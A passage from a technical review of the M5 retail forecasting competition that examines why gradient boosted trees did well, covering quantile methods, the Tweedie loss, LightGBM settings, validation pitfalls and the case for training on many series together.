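Lainder and Wolfinger (2022) warn in *Forecasting with gradient boosted trees* that trees are prone to overfitting and leakage when the level of a series changes over time. They credit their success to careful cross-validation, tuning and augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training data. *Uncertainty 上位の解法*, a set of Japanese notes on the leading solutions, quotes their description of the augmentation, "range-blended" boosting. They shifted the target and all input columns on the same scale together,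 so that the values spread across more of the bins in LightGBM's histograms. For instance, a row with average past sales of 10 and a target of 12 might also appear as 11 and 13.2. The trees then learn the relation between the two columns, because they cannot memorise that a past average of exactly 10 belongs to one particular product. Lainder and Wolfinger also tried neural networks, which according to the notes matched LightGBM on the three product levels and did worse on the others.

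Other leading teams combined different methods. The third-placed team, which *Uncertainty 上位の解法* lists as 21st in the accuracy contest, added up its accuracy forecasts to get medians for all levels, then worked outwards to the other quantiles. Its members describe their mixture of trees and networks in *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023). Chiew and Choong (2022), in *A solution for M5 Forecasting*, combined LightGBM and DeepAR differently at different levels and came 13th. Like GoodsForecast, they predicted the median separately from the other quantiles.

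The sixth-placed entry is the most instructive exception, because it used no machine learning and no price data. De Rezende and his colleagues at Lokad estimated multipliers for the weekday, the day of the month, the month and special events from each department's sales in each shop. They removed these effects from each product's sales and tracked the remaining level with exponential smoothing. They modelled daily sales with a negative binomial distribution, a standard choice for counts whose variance exceeds their mean, and simulated 10,000 possible futures for each series to get quantiles 28 days ahead. The entry scored 0.162, about 5% worse than the winner. On the 30,490 product-shop series, where sales are sparsest, this classical model with well-chosen seasonal effects was the best of all 909 entries, including every tree-based one.

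### Getting quantiles from trees

A boosted-tree model normally predicts one number per row. Januschowski and colleagues report that the leading M5 teams used two established ways around this.

One way to forecast quantiles is to train LightGBM on the pinball loss. For a quantile $u$, the gradient is $-u$ for every row whose true value lies above the prediction and $1-u$ for every row below it, regardless of the size of the error. The gradients in a leaf therefore add up to zero exactly when a share $u$ of its rows lies below the prediction, which is the definition of the quantile. The second derivative is zero, so the usual formula for the leaf value does not work, and LightGBM instead sets the leaf to the corresponding quantile of its residuals. This approach requires a separate model for each of the nine quantiles. Because the models are trained independently, the forecast for the 0.75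 quantile can occasionally be higher than the forecast for the 0.835 quantile.

The alternative is to keep an ordinary model and add its past errors to its forecasts. If a model's forecasts have been too low by more than four units on 2.5% of past days, its forecast plus four serves as the 0.975 quantile. In its basic form, known as conformal prediction, this gives every forecast an interval of the same width. That suits M5 poorly because some products sell 0.3 units a day and others 300, so the errors have to be scaled or grouped first.

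### The Level Set Forecaster

In 2021 Hasson, Wang and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, proposed a third way, which also starts from an ordinary model but groups the training rows by what the model predicts for them. They call it the Level Set Forecaster. It works as follows:

1. Train any model that predicts a single number, and apply it to all the training rows.
2. Sort the rows by prediction, and merge neighbouring predictions into bins until each bin holds some minimum number of rows.
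3. For a new row, make a prediction and find the bin with the closest training prediction.
4. Read the quantiles from the true values in that bin.

Suppose the model predicts 0.3 units for tomorrow, and the matching bin holds 200 training rows with predictions between 0.28 and 0.32. In 150 of those rows the product sold nothing, in 40 it sold one unit and in 10 it sold two. The median forecast is then 0, the 0.835 quantile is 1 and the 0.975 quantile is 2. These are all possible sales figures, and the interval is asymmetric, whereas a fixed band around 0.3 would extend below zero. The method can produce any quantile from a single trained model.

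Hasson and colleagues prove that the estimated distribution converges to the true one as the data grow, if the rows are independent and the underlying model converges to the true average. Sales on successive days are not independent, so the proof is only a rough guide for forecasting.

Januschowski and colleagues, four of whom developed the method, tested it on M5. They applied it to In's winning forecasts from the accuracy contest and compared the result with the five best entries in the uncertainty contest, at the product-shop level only. The figures are pinball losses weighted by series size, and lower is better.

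| Quantile | Level Set Forecaster | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0.086 | 0.064 | 0.055 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.747 | 0.713 | 0.766 |
| 0.975 | 0.218 | 0.182 | 0.197 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.204 |
| 0.995 | 0.086 | 0.055 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| Average of all nine | 0.356 | 0.336 | 0.357 | 0.354 | 0.347 | 0.361 |

Without any tuning, the Level Set Forecaster was on average about 6% worse than the winner and slightly better than the second- and fifth-placed entries. It would probably come fifth at best on this level, because the table shows the five best entries overall and omits Lokad's, which had the best official score on this level. Other missing teams might push it lower. Januschowski and colleagues' conclusion that it would comfortably make the top five on this level is therefore too generous.

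It is weakest at the top of the range, where it did worse than all five entries at both the 0.975 and 0.995 quantiles. At 0.995 its loss was more than 50% higher than the winner's. One likely cause is that the bins contain rows the model was trained on. The true values in those rows lie closer to the model's predictions than future sales will, so the high quantiles come out too low. In's recursive models add to the problem because they predict one day ahead in training but up to 28 days ahead in use. Filling the bins from held-out windows would address both problems, but the published test did not include this. The high quantiles matter most to a retailer because they determine how much stock to hold for a busy day.

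## Lag features, loss function, leaf size and learning rate in the M5 solutions

Many of the leading M5 entries resembled each other, probably because they were based on the same public code. In *Transfer learning for hierarchical forecasting*, Wellens, Udenio and Boute trace the winner's models to a notebook that another entrant shared on Kaggle during the contest. The notebook trains one recursive LightGBM model per shop. The winner, In, kept that design with small changes as one of his six kinds of model, and made the other five by varying the input columns, the settings or the group of series that each model was trained on.

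Bojer (2022), in *Understanding machine learning-based forecasting methods*, points out that many less successful teams also used LightGBM, so the choice of algorithm cannot explain the top results. He recommends ablation tests, in which a researcher removes or changes one part of a system at a time and measures how much accuracy falls. Few such tests exist for the M5 systems, and most of the evidence comes from later experiments on the same data and from comparisons between entries.

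### Input columns

*Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* lists the input columns, about 80 in all, used by Nodalpoints, the team that came 21st in the accuracy contest. The prize-winners other than Anderer used similar columns.

| Group | Nodalpoints' columns | What it lets a tree do |
|---|---|---|
| Lags | Sales 29 to 42 days earlier | Follow the product's own level and compare the same weekday in earlier weeks |
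| Rolling means | Mean sales over a window ending 28 days earlier | Estimate that level with less noise |
| Rolling spreads | Standard deviation over the same kind of window | Separate steady sellers from erratic ones with the same mean |
| Prices | Highest, lowest and mean past price, its spread, and the number of different prices | Detect a discount, and separate products that are often on offer from those with one steady price |
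| Calendar | Four classes of event, and SNAP days | Raise or lower the forecast for particular days |
| Identifiers | Product, department, shop | Treat one product or shop differently from the rest |
| Category averages | Mean sales for each label | Divide thousands of products into high and low sellers with one cut |

Lags and rolling statistics indicate a product's rough sales level, and the other columns adjust that level for the day. A rolling mean estimates the level better than a single lag. If a product sells one unit a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1, sales on a single past day typically differ from the true average by about 1 unit, but the mean of 28 days differs by only about 0.19. Category averages are riskier because an average that includes the row's own sales leaks the target. CatBoost's ordered statistics prevent this leak.

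In *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026) measured how much a tuned LightGBM model relies on some of these columns by switching them off after training. On M5, setting every price to the product's regular price raised the error for single products in single shops by 0.001. Switching off events and SNAP days as well brought the increase to 0.006, which is less than 1%. The same test on six product categories from Dominick's, a Chicago grocery chain, raised the error by 0.075 to 0.195. Dominick's data include a promotion code, but the M5 data show promotions only indirectly, through prices and SNAP days.

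The calendar may still have been useful in M5, because the test covers only the lowest level of the hierarchy, where random variation hides most of the effect of an event, and three quarters of the M5 score came from totals. Past sales mattered more even at the lowest level. Iyer and Dabbeeru also tested a neural network that keeps a running state for each product and updates it using the planned prices and promotions. On M5, removing all but the last few weeks of its sales history raised its error by 0.044, about twice as much as removing prices and events.

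They also tested identifiers by keeping a fifth of the products out of training and then forecasting them from their recent sales. LightGBM with a product label forecast only 66% to 93% of what these products sold, and its error was up to 0.311 higher than that of a model trained on all products. Without the label, the increase was at most 0.061, but the model was less accurate on the products it had been trained on. The trees probably learn part of each product's sales level from its label instead of its recent sales, and that part is missing for a new product. Every product in M5's test period had a sales history, so this weakness did not affect contest scores.

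### Forecasting without lags

Anderer, the runner-up, gave his LightGBM models no past sales, so his entry is the closest M5 has to a test of how necessary lags are. His models were clearly worse for single products. His error was 2.6% higher than In's at the product-shop level and 5.9% higher for products summed over all shops, where he also did worse than exponential smoothing. Among the top 50 teams, he ranked 48th or 49th on each of the three product levels but first for states, categories, departments and state-category combinations.

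A model without lags can still learn that a product sells more on Saturdays or at a lower price, but it cannot detect that the product's sales doubled last month. Such changes are common for single products and partly cancel in the totals, leaving the overall trend. Anderer took that trend from N-BEATS, so his entry as a whole did use sales history. His LightGBM models also differ from In's in their loss function, which he designed to penalise forecasts that are too high at a different rate from those that are too low.

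Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, ran another model without lags, a separate linear regression for each product in each shop, with price, weekday, month and events as inputs. Its overall error on the final M5 window was 0.669, about the same as the best official benchmark's 0.671, but its product-shop error was higher, at 0.953 against 0.915. Over five windows, LightGBM models with In's columns had product-shop errors 8% to 10% lower than the regressions did. Part of that gap comes from training on all series together and from using trees.

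Together, these comparisons suggest that lags reduced product-shop errors by between 3% and 10%. Lags mattered less for the totals, provided that something else supplied the trend.

### Zeros and the Tweedie loss

About 68% of the daily sales figures in M5 are zero, so the choice of training loss strongly affects what the trees learn. As with the contest's score, absolute error favours a forecast of 0 for a slow-selling product, while squared error favours its average daily sales. Absolute error gives each day the same influence on the forecast, so the many days without sales outweigh the few with them. Under squared error, a day's influence is proportional to the gap between its sales and the forecast.

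Forecasting 0 for thousands of slow-selling products makes the total for the shop far too low, which badly hurts the score in a contest that gives most of its weight to totals. Iyer and Dabbeeru had this problem with a pretrained neural network. Its median forecasts added up to far less than M5's total sales, so they used its mean forecasts instead.

Squared error aims at the right quantity, but it assumes that all sales figures are equally noisy. In reality, a product that sells 100 a day varies by many more units than one that sells one a day. The Tweedie loss allows for this. It assumes that the variance of sales around their expected value $\mu$ is proportional to $\mu^p$, where $p$ is the variance power. At $p = 0$ the variance is constant, which corresponds to squared error, and at $p = 1$ it is proportional to the mean, as in the Poisson distribution for counts. Between 1 and 2, the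 Tweedie distribution describes a random number of purchases, each of random size, so zero has a positive probability and large values form a long right tail. For actual sales $y$ the loss is

$$L(y, \mu) = -\frac{y\,\mu^{1-p}}{1-p} + \frac{\mu^{2-p}}{2-p}.$$

LightGBM lets its trees add up to the logarithm of $\mu$. The gradient and second derivative that it needs for the leaf values are then

$$g = \mu^{1-p}(\mu - y), \qquad h = (2-p)\,\mu^{2-p} + (p-1)\,y\,\mu^{1-p}.$$

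The gradient is the squared-error gradient, $\mu - y$, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the forecast $\mu$. For rows with the same forecast, the gradients therefore still add up to zero when the forecast equals the average of their $y$ values.

Tweedie loss gives high-volume products less weight than squared error does. If forecasts are 10% off for two products, one selling 100 units a day and the other selling one, squared error makes the larger product's loss 10,000 times as large. With Tweedie loss, the ratio is 63 at a variance power of $p = 1.1$ and 10 at $p = 1.5$. A lower ratio lets the trees learn shared patterns from many products instead of from the few largest.

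The logarithm also helps a global model. A leaf value of 0.22 raises every forecast in the leaf by about a quarter, from 2 to 2.5 or from 200 to 250, so a single split on Saturday can work for both slow and fast sellers. The logarithm prevents negative forecasts too.

Miyahara, In, and Jeon and Seong all used Tweedie loss, and Lahoud used the closely related Poisson loss. Nodalpoints' tables of settings list a Tweedie power of 1.1, although the text of their paper gives 1.5, LightGBM's default. At 1.1, Tweedie loss is almost the same as Poisson loss.

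The closest thing to a measurement of how much Tweedie loss improved the M5 forecasts comes from Nodalpoints, who trained two similar neural networks, one on squared error and one on Tweedie loss. Averaged over three validation windows, the error was 0.679 with squared error and 0.667 with Tweedie loss. Tweedie loss did better on two of the three windows, but the networks also differed in their training data. Iyer and Dabbeeru's search for better LightGBM settings switched from Tweedie to Poisson loss on two of nine data sets and kept Tweedie on the other seven, including M5. Using a loss that is minimised by forecasting the average was probably essential, but the choice among such losses seems to have changed the error by a few per cent at most.

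### Leaves, learning rate and number of trees

Nodalpoints published their LightGBM settings in full. They are far from the defaults.

| Setting | LightGBM default | One model for all shops | One model per shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf count | 31 | 2,047 | 2,047 |
| Minimum rows per leaf | 20 | 4,095 | 4,095 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Number of trees | 100 | 1,300 | 700 to 1,600 |
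| Share of rows used for each tree | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| Share of columns used for each tree | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| Bins per column | 255 | 100 | 100 |

An evenly balanced tree with 2,047 leaves can apply about eleven conditions in a row, compared with about five for a tree with 31 leaves. One leaf of the larger tree might cover food products with a recent price cut, in Texas shops, on a Saturday when shoppers can use SNAP. Leaves with few rows can have values that are mostly noise, and the large minimum number of rows per leaf guards against this. If daily sales have a standard deviation of 2 units, the average of 20 rows is typically off by 0.45 units and the average of 4,095 rows by only 0.03.

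The minimum of 4,095 rows per leaf can keep a tree from reaching the limit of 2,047 leaves. One shop has 3,049 products and at most 1,941 days of training data, or about 5.9 million rows, and each tree sees 60% of them. A tree can therefore have no more than about 870 leaves, so the limit never takes effect in the models for single shops. It can take effect in the model for all shops, which has ten times as many rows. On a data set of 500,000 rows, the same settings would allow at most 73 leaves per tree, so copying them to smaller data may produce a very different model.

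The low learning rates are much of the reason for the large number of trees. Sampling rows and columns makes successive trees differ, so their errors partly average out. It also makes each tree somewhat less accurate, which is another reason to use many. In's 220 models contained 660,000 trees, an average of 3,000 each.

Early stopping can choose the number of trees automatically, but In and Miyahara did not use it. With only four weeks of held-out data, the stopping point depends partly on what happened in those weeks. If sales were unusually high, a model that forecasts too much looks better than it is. Nodalpoints' tree counts range from 700 for one Californian shop to 1,600 for another, and some of that spread may be noise from the validation windows. Lahoud used early stopping with a random sample of 500 days, so his stopping point did not depend on a single month.

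### How much tuning gains

The winner, In, left most settings alone. Wellens and his colleagues note that 210 of In's models have identical settings, and Miyahara came fourth without tuning his. Wellens and his colleagues also tested a faster way to train, fitting models for a few shops, copying the trees to similar shops and adjusting them to each new shop's data. This cut training time by roughly a quarter and left accuracy about the same.

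Iyer and Dabbeeru's 2026 study gives the most detailed evidence on the settings. They made 557 LightGBM runs on M5, the Favorita data, six Dominick's categories and a set of breakfast products sold in 77 shops. Their search changed one setting at a time, including the leaf count, the minimum data per leaf, the learning rate, the number of trees, the loss, column sampling and the lag windows. If a change looked good with one random seed, the search tried it with two more, and kept it only if the average over all three beat the current settings by at least the normal spread between seeds. Iyer and Dabbeeru also scored the final settings on a later window that they never used to make decisions.

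| Data set | Changes kept | Error on search windows | Error on later window |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | A quarter of the leaves | −7.8% | −5.6% |
| Favorita | Four times the rows per leaf, Poisson loss, half the learning rate | −37.1% | −0.5% |
| Breakfast products | Double the learning rate | −2.4% | 0.0% |
| Analgesics | A quarter of the leaves | −3.6% | +0.9% |
| Bottled juice | Poisson loss, 80% of columns per tree | −4.8% | +1.9% |
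| Cheese | A longer rolling window | −1.7% | +0.7% |
| Frozen entrees | Four times the leaves | −18.5% | +6.6% |
| Soft drinks | A quarter of the leaves, 255 bins | −4.0% | +16.6% |
| Snack crackers | Double the number of trees | −2.0% | −0.2% |

The search kept only changes that helped on the search windows, so gains there were expected. On the later window, the tuned settings did better on three data sets, equally well on one and worse on five. Across all the changes tested with three seeds, the gain on the search windows had a correlation of only 0.05 with the gain on the later window, so whether a change helped in one period was almost no guide to whether it would help in the next.

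M5 is the clearest exception, since a smaller leaf count helped on both the search windows and the later one. The gain was about 0.03 to 0.05, compared with a difference of about 0.003 between random seeds. But not every data set did best with fewer leaves. On the search windows, three did best with a quarter of the leaves and one with four times as many.

On the Favorita data, LightGBM's error on the search windows was 0.922 with the starting settings, and larger leaves, Poisson loss and a lower learning rate reduced it to 0.580. On the later window, the starting settings did almost as well as the tuned ones, with an error of 0.576 against 0.573. Poor settings may therefore do no harm for months and then fail badly, and tuning may help more by preventing such failures than by steadily improving accuracy.

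Good settings also transfer poorly between datasets. The settings Iyer and Dabbeeru found on M5 did worse on Favorita than settings tuned on Favorita, which is consistent with Zanotti's erratic results using settings from contest winners. When Iyer and Dabbeeru retuned LightGBM for forecasts 52 weeks ahead on the Dominick's data, the new settings were clearly better than the old in 5 comparisons and clearly worse in 11.

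### Recursive and direct models over five windows

The choice between recursive and direct forecasting had a larger and less predictable effect. Ma and Fildes trained a LightGBM model of each kind on all 30,490 series, using features from In's solution. Their direct model left out the rolling lags that need recent sales. The table gives each model's errors on five consecutive 28-day windows in 2016. The public leaderboard used the fourth window, and the final ranking used the fifth.

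| Window | Recursive, overall score | Direct, overall score | Recursive, product-shop level | Direct, product-shop level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–28 February | 0.597 | 0.680 | 0.817 | 0.827 |
| 29 February–27 March | 0.669 | 0.683 | 0.824 | 0.852 |
| 28 March–24 April | 0.658 | 0.515 | 0.845 | 0.867 |
| 25 April–22 May | 0.477 | 0.652 | 0.814 | 0.835 |
| 23 May–19 June | 0.660 | 0.510 | 0.867 | 0.872 |
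| Average | 0.612 | 0.608 | 0.833 | 0.851 |

For single products, the recursive model was better in every window, by about 2% on average, even though recursive forecasts are usually expected to suffer from accumulating errors. The recursive model can use the latest sales, and when a product's sales have just changed, this seems to help more than the accumulated errors hurt.

On the overall score, however, the recursive and direct models were practically equal over all five windows, though each was far better than the other in some of them. On total sales alone, the recursive model's error ranged from 0.213 to 0.589 and the direct model's from 0.188 to 0.565.

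Feeding forecasts back in as inputs can produce such swings. If a model's only input is the mean of the previous seven days, and it always forecasts 1% less than that mean, its first forecast is 1% too low. The low forecasts then enter the mean and pull later forecasts down further, so by day 28 the forecast is about 7% too low. This error is small next to the random variation in a single product's sales, but if the same drift affects thousands of products, it becomes the main error in their total.

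The direct model does not use its own forecasts as inputs, but if sales across the chain have risen over the past four weeks, its lags will not include the rise and all its forecasts will be too low.

Training does not correct either problem. Ma and Fildes point out that the squared error of a total is the sum of the individual squared errors plus a term for every pair of series, which is large when the two errors tend to have the same sign. M5 has 30,490 individual terms but about 465 million pairs. The training loss contains only the individual terms, so two models can have almost the same loss and still differ widely in their errors on the totals.

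Miyahara trained separate models for each week. Bojer describes a compromise used by the winners of the uncertainty contest, who trained single models with the number of days ahead as an input column. This requires a copy of every row for each day ahead. For M5 that would turn 59 million rows into about 1.7 billion, which helps to explain why the winners trained on a sample.

### Why averaging helps

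In's final forecast was the plain average of recursive and direct models. In and Jung say that combining them improved accuracy and robustness because the two kinds of model complement each other. Part of this benefit is guaranteed, because for any series the scaled error of an average of two forecasts can never exceed the average of their errors. An average of Ma and Fildes' two models would therefore have scored at most 0.585 on the final window, against 0.660 for the worse model alone.

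How much averaging the recursive and direct forecasts helps depends on how similar their errors are. If the recursive forecast for total sales is 6% too high and the direct one 4% too low, their average is only 1% too high. If both are 5% too high, so is their average. The errors will often differ, since the recursive model's come largely from feedback and the direct model's from old information. In's average of six forecasts scored 0.520 on the final window. Ma and Fildes' direct model alone scored 0.510, which would have won the contest, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would do so well in June.

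Nodalpoints combined more varied models, taking a geometric average of two sets of LightGBM models and two kinds of neural network, with most of the weight on the trees. On the window that ended on 22 May, the trees scored about 0.47 and the networks about 0.70. On the window before it, one of the networks scored 0.577, better than both sets of trees, at 0.641 and 0.671. The combination varied less, scoring 0.531 and 0.519 on the two windows. The printed training dates for the later window overlap with the window itself, which would make the trees' score there too good. But Ma and Fildes' recursive model scored a similar 0.477 on that window, so the dates are probably a misprint.

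The table compares the measured effects on M5 as percentages of the error. The effects come from different experiments, so only their rough order means much.

| Change | Measured by | Effect on error |
|---|---|---|
| Combining trees with neural networks, compared with the best single member | Nodalpoints, three windows | −7% |
| Averaging LightGBM with a neural network, compared with LightGBM alone | Iyer and Dabbeeru, four windows | −6% |
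| Using a quarter of the leaves | Iyer and Dabbeeru, one later window | −6% |
| One model per shop instead of one for all | Nodalpoints, three windows | −2% |
| Recursive instead of direct, product-shop level | Ma and Fildes, five windows | −2% |
| Removing prices, events and SNAP days, product-shop level | Iyer and Dabbeeru, four windows | +1% |

Averaging is the more dependable of the two largest gains. In Iyer and Dabbeeru's tests on windows not used for tuning, the average of LightGBM and the neural network beat LightGBM alone by 2% to 10% on eight of the nine data sets and lost by 1.5% on the ninth. The gains from tuned settings mostly disappeared on the later window.

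Small improvements in score could still change a team's rank. Two hours before the contest closed, Nodalpoints found that lightly smoothing the forecasts from one day to the next improved them, but had time to apply this only in the uncertainty contest. In the accuracy contest, it would have moved the team from 21st to 18th, a difference in score of about 0.002.

### Validation and the choice of an entry

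Anderer and In both validated on the last four 28-day windows of known data, and Miyahara on the last five. To choose a combination that was both accurate and stable, In looked at the average and standard deviation of the errors across the windows. Nodalpoints used the last two windows and a third from exactly 52 weeks before the test period, which covers the same season. They then retrained on all the data before making the final forecasts. Bojer notes a risk in this common practice, because the retrained model is untested. Some Kaggle entrants instead average the forecasts of the models from validation, which have been tested but were not trained on the most recent data.

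Even four validation windows could not settle the most important choices, such as whether to use a recursive or a direct model. Over the four windows before the test period, Ma and Fildes' recursive model averaged 0.600 and their direct model 0.633, which agrees with In's finding that recursive models were more accurate on average. But the difference varied so much between windows that the standard error of its average was about 0.07, twice the average itself. On the test window, the direct model was much more accurate. An entrant who had followed the validation scores and submitted only the recursive model would have scored 0.660, barely better than exponential smoothing.

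Teams that relied on the public leaderboard were worse off because it covered a single window that suited recursive models unusually well. Many entrants also found that they could improve their public score by multiplying all forecasts by a constant slightly above 1, but a constant below 1 would have worked better on the test window. Miyahara's method had scored between 0.509 and 0.656 in validation, and according to Ma and Fildes, his team did not expect the high rank it achieved.

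Makridakis and colleagues, who organised the M5, measured how often teams chose the wrong forecast as their final entry by comparing it with the best one each team had submitted at any time.

| Benchmark | Teams whose best forecast beat it | Teams whose final entry beat it | Share that had a winning forecast but did not enter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the last day | 3,510 (63.7%) | 2,666 (48.4%) | 24% |
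| Repeating the last week | 2,685 (48.8%) | 1,972 (35.8%) | 27% |
| Exponential smoothing | 672 (12.2%) | 415 (7.5%) | 38% |

More than a third of the teams that had made a forecast better than exponential smoothing entered a worse one, which the organisers attributed to misleading validation scores.

The figures overstate the mistakes somewhat, because they compare the entry with the forecast that turned out best. Teams submitted 16 sets of forecasts on average, and one of them may beat the benchmark in a particular month by luck, in which case no sound validation method would have picked it out. Ma and Fildes call the final M5 rankings something of a lottery for similar reasons, and recommend that future contests score entries on several successive windows.

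## Explanations offered after M5, and how well they hold up

Boosted trees may have dominated M5 because they forecast retail sales better than other methods, because LightGBM is easy to use, because most entrants already knew it, or because a single month of sales decided the ranking. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would keep the input columns and training data fixed, change only the learning algorithm, and measure how much the error changes.

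M5 can't be used for that test because its entries differed in too many ways. Bojer divides a machine-learning forecast into 13 components. The algorithm and its loss together are one, and the others include the input columns, the choice of training rows, the strategy for the forecast horizon, the pooling of series, validation and final adjustments. He compared the winning entry in the uncertainty contest with a high-placed entry that used a recurrent neural network. The two had similar inputs but differed in nearly everything else. For example, the winners left out holiday months and validated on whole held-out years, while the other team gave extra weight to the two latest years and validated on four eight-week windows. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the gap between their results came from the trees.

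Bojer doubts that LightGBM itself helped much, because many weak entries used it too. It could still have given a 2% or 3% gain to a team that did everything else well, and only about 3% separated first place from third.

### Software that works at the first attempt

Januschowski and colleagues, most of them forecasters at Amazon, had expected neural networks to do best on data like M5's. They attribute the success of tree models mainly to mature software. An entrant can treat LightGBM as a black box and spend the four months of a contest on input columns, validation and ensembles. Useful columns are also easy to share because they take a few lines of code and work in anyone's LightGBM model, whereas a part of one neural network rarely fits into another. None of the top M5 entrants reported changing LightGBM's code, but the M4 winner had to write a custom model.

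Besides scaling and missing values, they point out that LightGBM came with the Tweedie loss, while no deep-learning package for forecasting had it, so Jeon and Seong had to program it themselves. The default settings also usually give a competitive first attempt. One entrant who put minimal work into the input columns came 59th with LightGBM.

To show how much less dependable neural networks were than boosted trees, Januschowski and colleagues ran two networks, DeepAR and MQCNN, on M5's product-shop series. They first ran DeepAR with its default assumption that sales follow Student's t distribution, a symmetric bell curve with heavy tails. They then changed only that setting, to the negative binomial distribution, which suits counts. MQCNN forecasts quantiles directly, and they left its settings unchanged. The table compares the networks' pinball losses with those of Lainder and Wolfinger's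 LightGBM entry, which won the uncertainty contest.

| Model | Quantile 0.025 | Quantile 0.5 | Quantile 0.75 | Quantile 0.975 | Quantile 0.995 | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning LightGBM entry | 0.050 | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.182 | 0.055 | 0.336 |
| DeepAR, default | 0.075 | 0.766 | 0.821 | 0.430 | 0.310 | 0.440 |
| DeepAR, one setting changed | 0.061 | 0.705 | 0.699 | 0.202 | 0.074 | 0.347 |
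| MQCNN, default | 0.051 | 0.712 | 0.709 | 0.213 | 0.084 | 0.351 |

Changing the distribution cut DeepAR's average loss from 0.440 to 0.347. About 90% of the gain came from quantiles above the median, probably because the original distribution's heavy tails had put the upper limits much too high. As Januschowski and colleagues argue, an entrant who tried DeepAR with its default settings would have had good reason to drop it.

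The same figures also weaken this explanation. With one setting changed, DeepAR equalled the fourth-placed entry at this level and beat those in second, third and fifth place. MQCNN beat the same three with its default settings. The leading LightGBM users had made the same kind of change, replacing the default squared error with Tweedie or quantile loss. The comparison doesn't include LightGBM with its default settings, so it can't show that trees are less sensitive to settings.

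Zanotti's comparison of global models on M5 and VN1, which also included neural networks, is a fairer test. The networks had the same calendar, event and identifier columns as the other models, but no precomputed lags because they read the sales history directly. The errors are measured on individual products, with the models retrained weekly.

| Model | Error on M5 | Error on VN1 |
|---|---|---|
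| XGBoost | 0.738 | 1.898 |
| LightGBM | 0.754 | 3.540 |
| Linear regression | 0.760 | 7.564 |
| N-BEATSx (N-BEATS with covariates) | 0.798 | 1.704 |
| Plain feed-forward network | 0.804 | 1.554 |
| N-HiTS (a relative of N-BEATS) | 0.811 | 1.705 |
| Convolutional network | 0.849 | 1.960 |
| Recurrent network | not run | 1.960 |
| Random forest | not run | 1.871 |

On M5, where good LightGBM settings were public, XGBoost and LightGBM had errors 5% to 13% lower than the networks'. Their errors also varied less. Zanotti tried ten retraining schedules, and LightGBM scored 0.754 under every one, while N-BEATSx ranged from 0.797 to 0.807.

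On VN1, where no settings were public, the simplest network did best. Its error was 18% lower than XGBoost's and less than half of LightGBM's. The recurrent and convolutional networks both scored 1.960 under all ten schedules, which suggests that they had learned little more than a fixed forecast, yet they still beat LightGBM. Unsuitable settings also raised LightGBM's error by more than half in Iyer and Dabbeeru's runs on the Favorita data. Some of the software's apparent robustness therefore comes from what earlier contestants had learned about its settings. That knowledge is an advantage in a contest on retail sales, but it doesn't carry over to every new data set.

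Speed also depends on the settings. LightGBM with contest-sized settings was the slowest model Zanotti ran on M5. His computing times for frequent and rare retraining imply that one round of training took about 13 minutes for LightGBM, under five for XGBoost and two to four for the neural networks, which could use a graphics processor.

Januschowski and colleagues list ensembling among the things entrants had time for once they had settled on a learner. But averaging more learners was not enough by itself to improve accuracy. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) uses the same two data sets and averages the most accurate models, chosen using their test errors. On M5, XGBoost alone scored 0.739. Averaging it with LightGBM raised the error to 0.741, and averaging the best five models, two of them networks, raised it to 0.748. On VN1, averaging the best two models, both networks, lowered the error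 to 1.478, from 1.554 for the better one alone. The earlier gains from averaging on M5 came from models that differed in their horizon strategy or were closer to each other in accuracy, and an equal-weight average with clearly weaker models loses those gains.

### Training on many series at once

All five M5 prize-winners trained on many series together, while the exponential-smoothing benchmark was fitted to each series separately. This pooling might explain the winners' success. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020) make the theoretical case for pooling in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, without assuming that the series are similar.

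They first show that a global model can, in principle, produce the same forecasts as a local method. A local method may fit a different formula to each series. But different series have different histories, so one sufficiently flexible formula can map each history to the forecast that its local formula would have given. If two series are identical, the local method also gives them the same forecast. The global model may need to use more of each series' history, though. A model that uses only the past four weeks of sales cannot distinguish two products whose sales were the same in those weeks but different a year ago.

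The gain comes from overfitting less. Scale the errors to lie between 0 and 1, and let $E_{\text{in}}$ be the average error on the training data and $E_{\text{out}}$ the expected error on new data. With probability of at least $1-\delta$,

$$E_{\text{out}} < E_{\text{in}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log C + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}},$$

where $K$ is the number of series, $N$ the number of effectively independent observations in each, and $C$ the number of different models that the method could have ended up with. For a global method, $C$ stays the same however many series there are. For a local method it is the product of the choices for every series, so it explodes.

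If each of M5's 30,490 product-shop series is worth 100 independent observations and $\delta$ is 0.05, a local method that picks one of three formulas for each series has $3^{30{,}490}$ possible outcomes and a square-root term of 0.074. Adding series doesn't reduce this term. For a global method that picks one formula out of a million, the term is 0.0017. The global method can therefore be far more complicated than any single local model, as long as it fits the training data about as well as the local models do together.

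The bound assumes that the series are independent. M5's are not, since one holiday affects thousands of them, so the real advantage is smaller than the bound suggests. The experiments still agree with the theory. Montero-Manso and Hyndman fitted one linear formula with 25 coefficients to 617 monthly series from the first M competition, and it beat standard local methods, one of which needed about 1,600 coefficients. Across four families of contest data, the local methods fitted the training data more closely than the global ones but lost more accuracy on new data. On two data sets with many zeros, the type closest to M5, even global models with a very short memory beat the local ones by a wide margin.

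Nothing in this argument is specific to trees. When Montero-Manso and Hyndman gave different learners the same lags from M3's monthly series, XGBoost did worse than linear regression, and a neural network did best. They barely tuned XGBoost, though, and warn against drawing general conclusions about trees from this result. M3's series also have strong trends, which trees can't extend. On M5, where Zanotti gave the learners identical columns, pooled linear regression came within 1% of LightGBM and 3% of XGBoost. This suggests that for single products, a very simple learner can forecast almost as well as boosted trees from the same good pooled table.

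Pooling is not sufficient either, since the organisers' global benchmarks pooled all the series and still did worse than repeating the previous week's sales. Good features and pooling had to be combined, and the combination helped whichever learner a team used. This explains why machine learning could beat methods that treat each series separately, but not why trees took more of the top places than networks.

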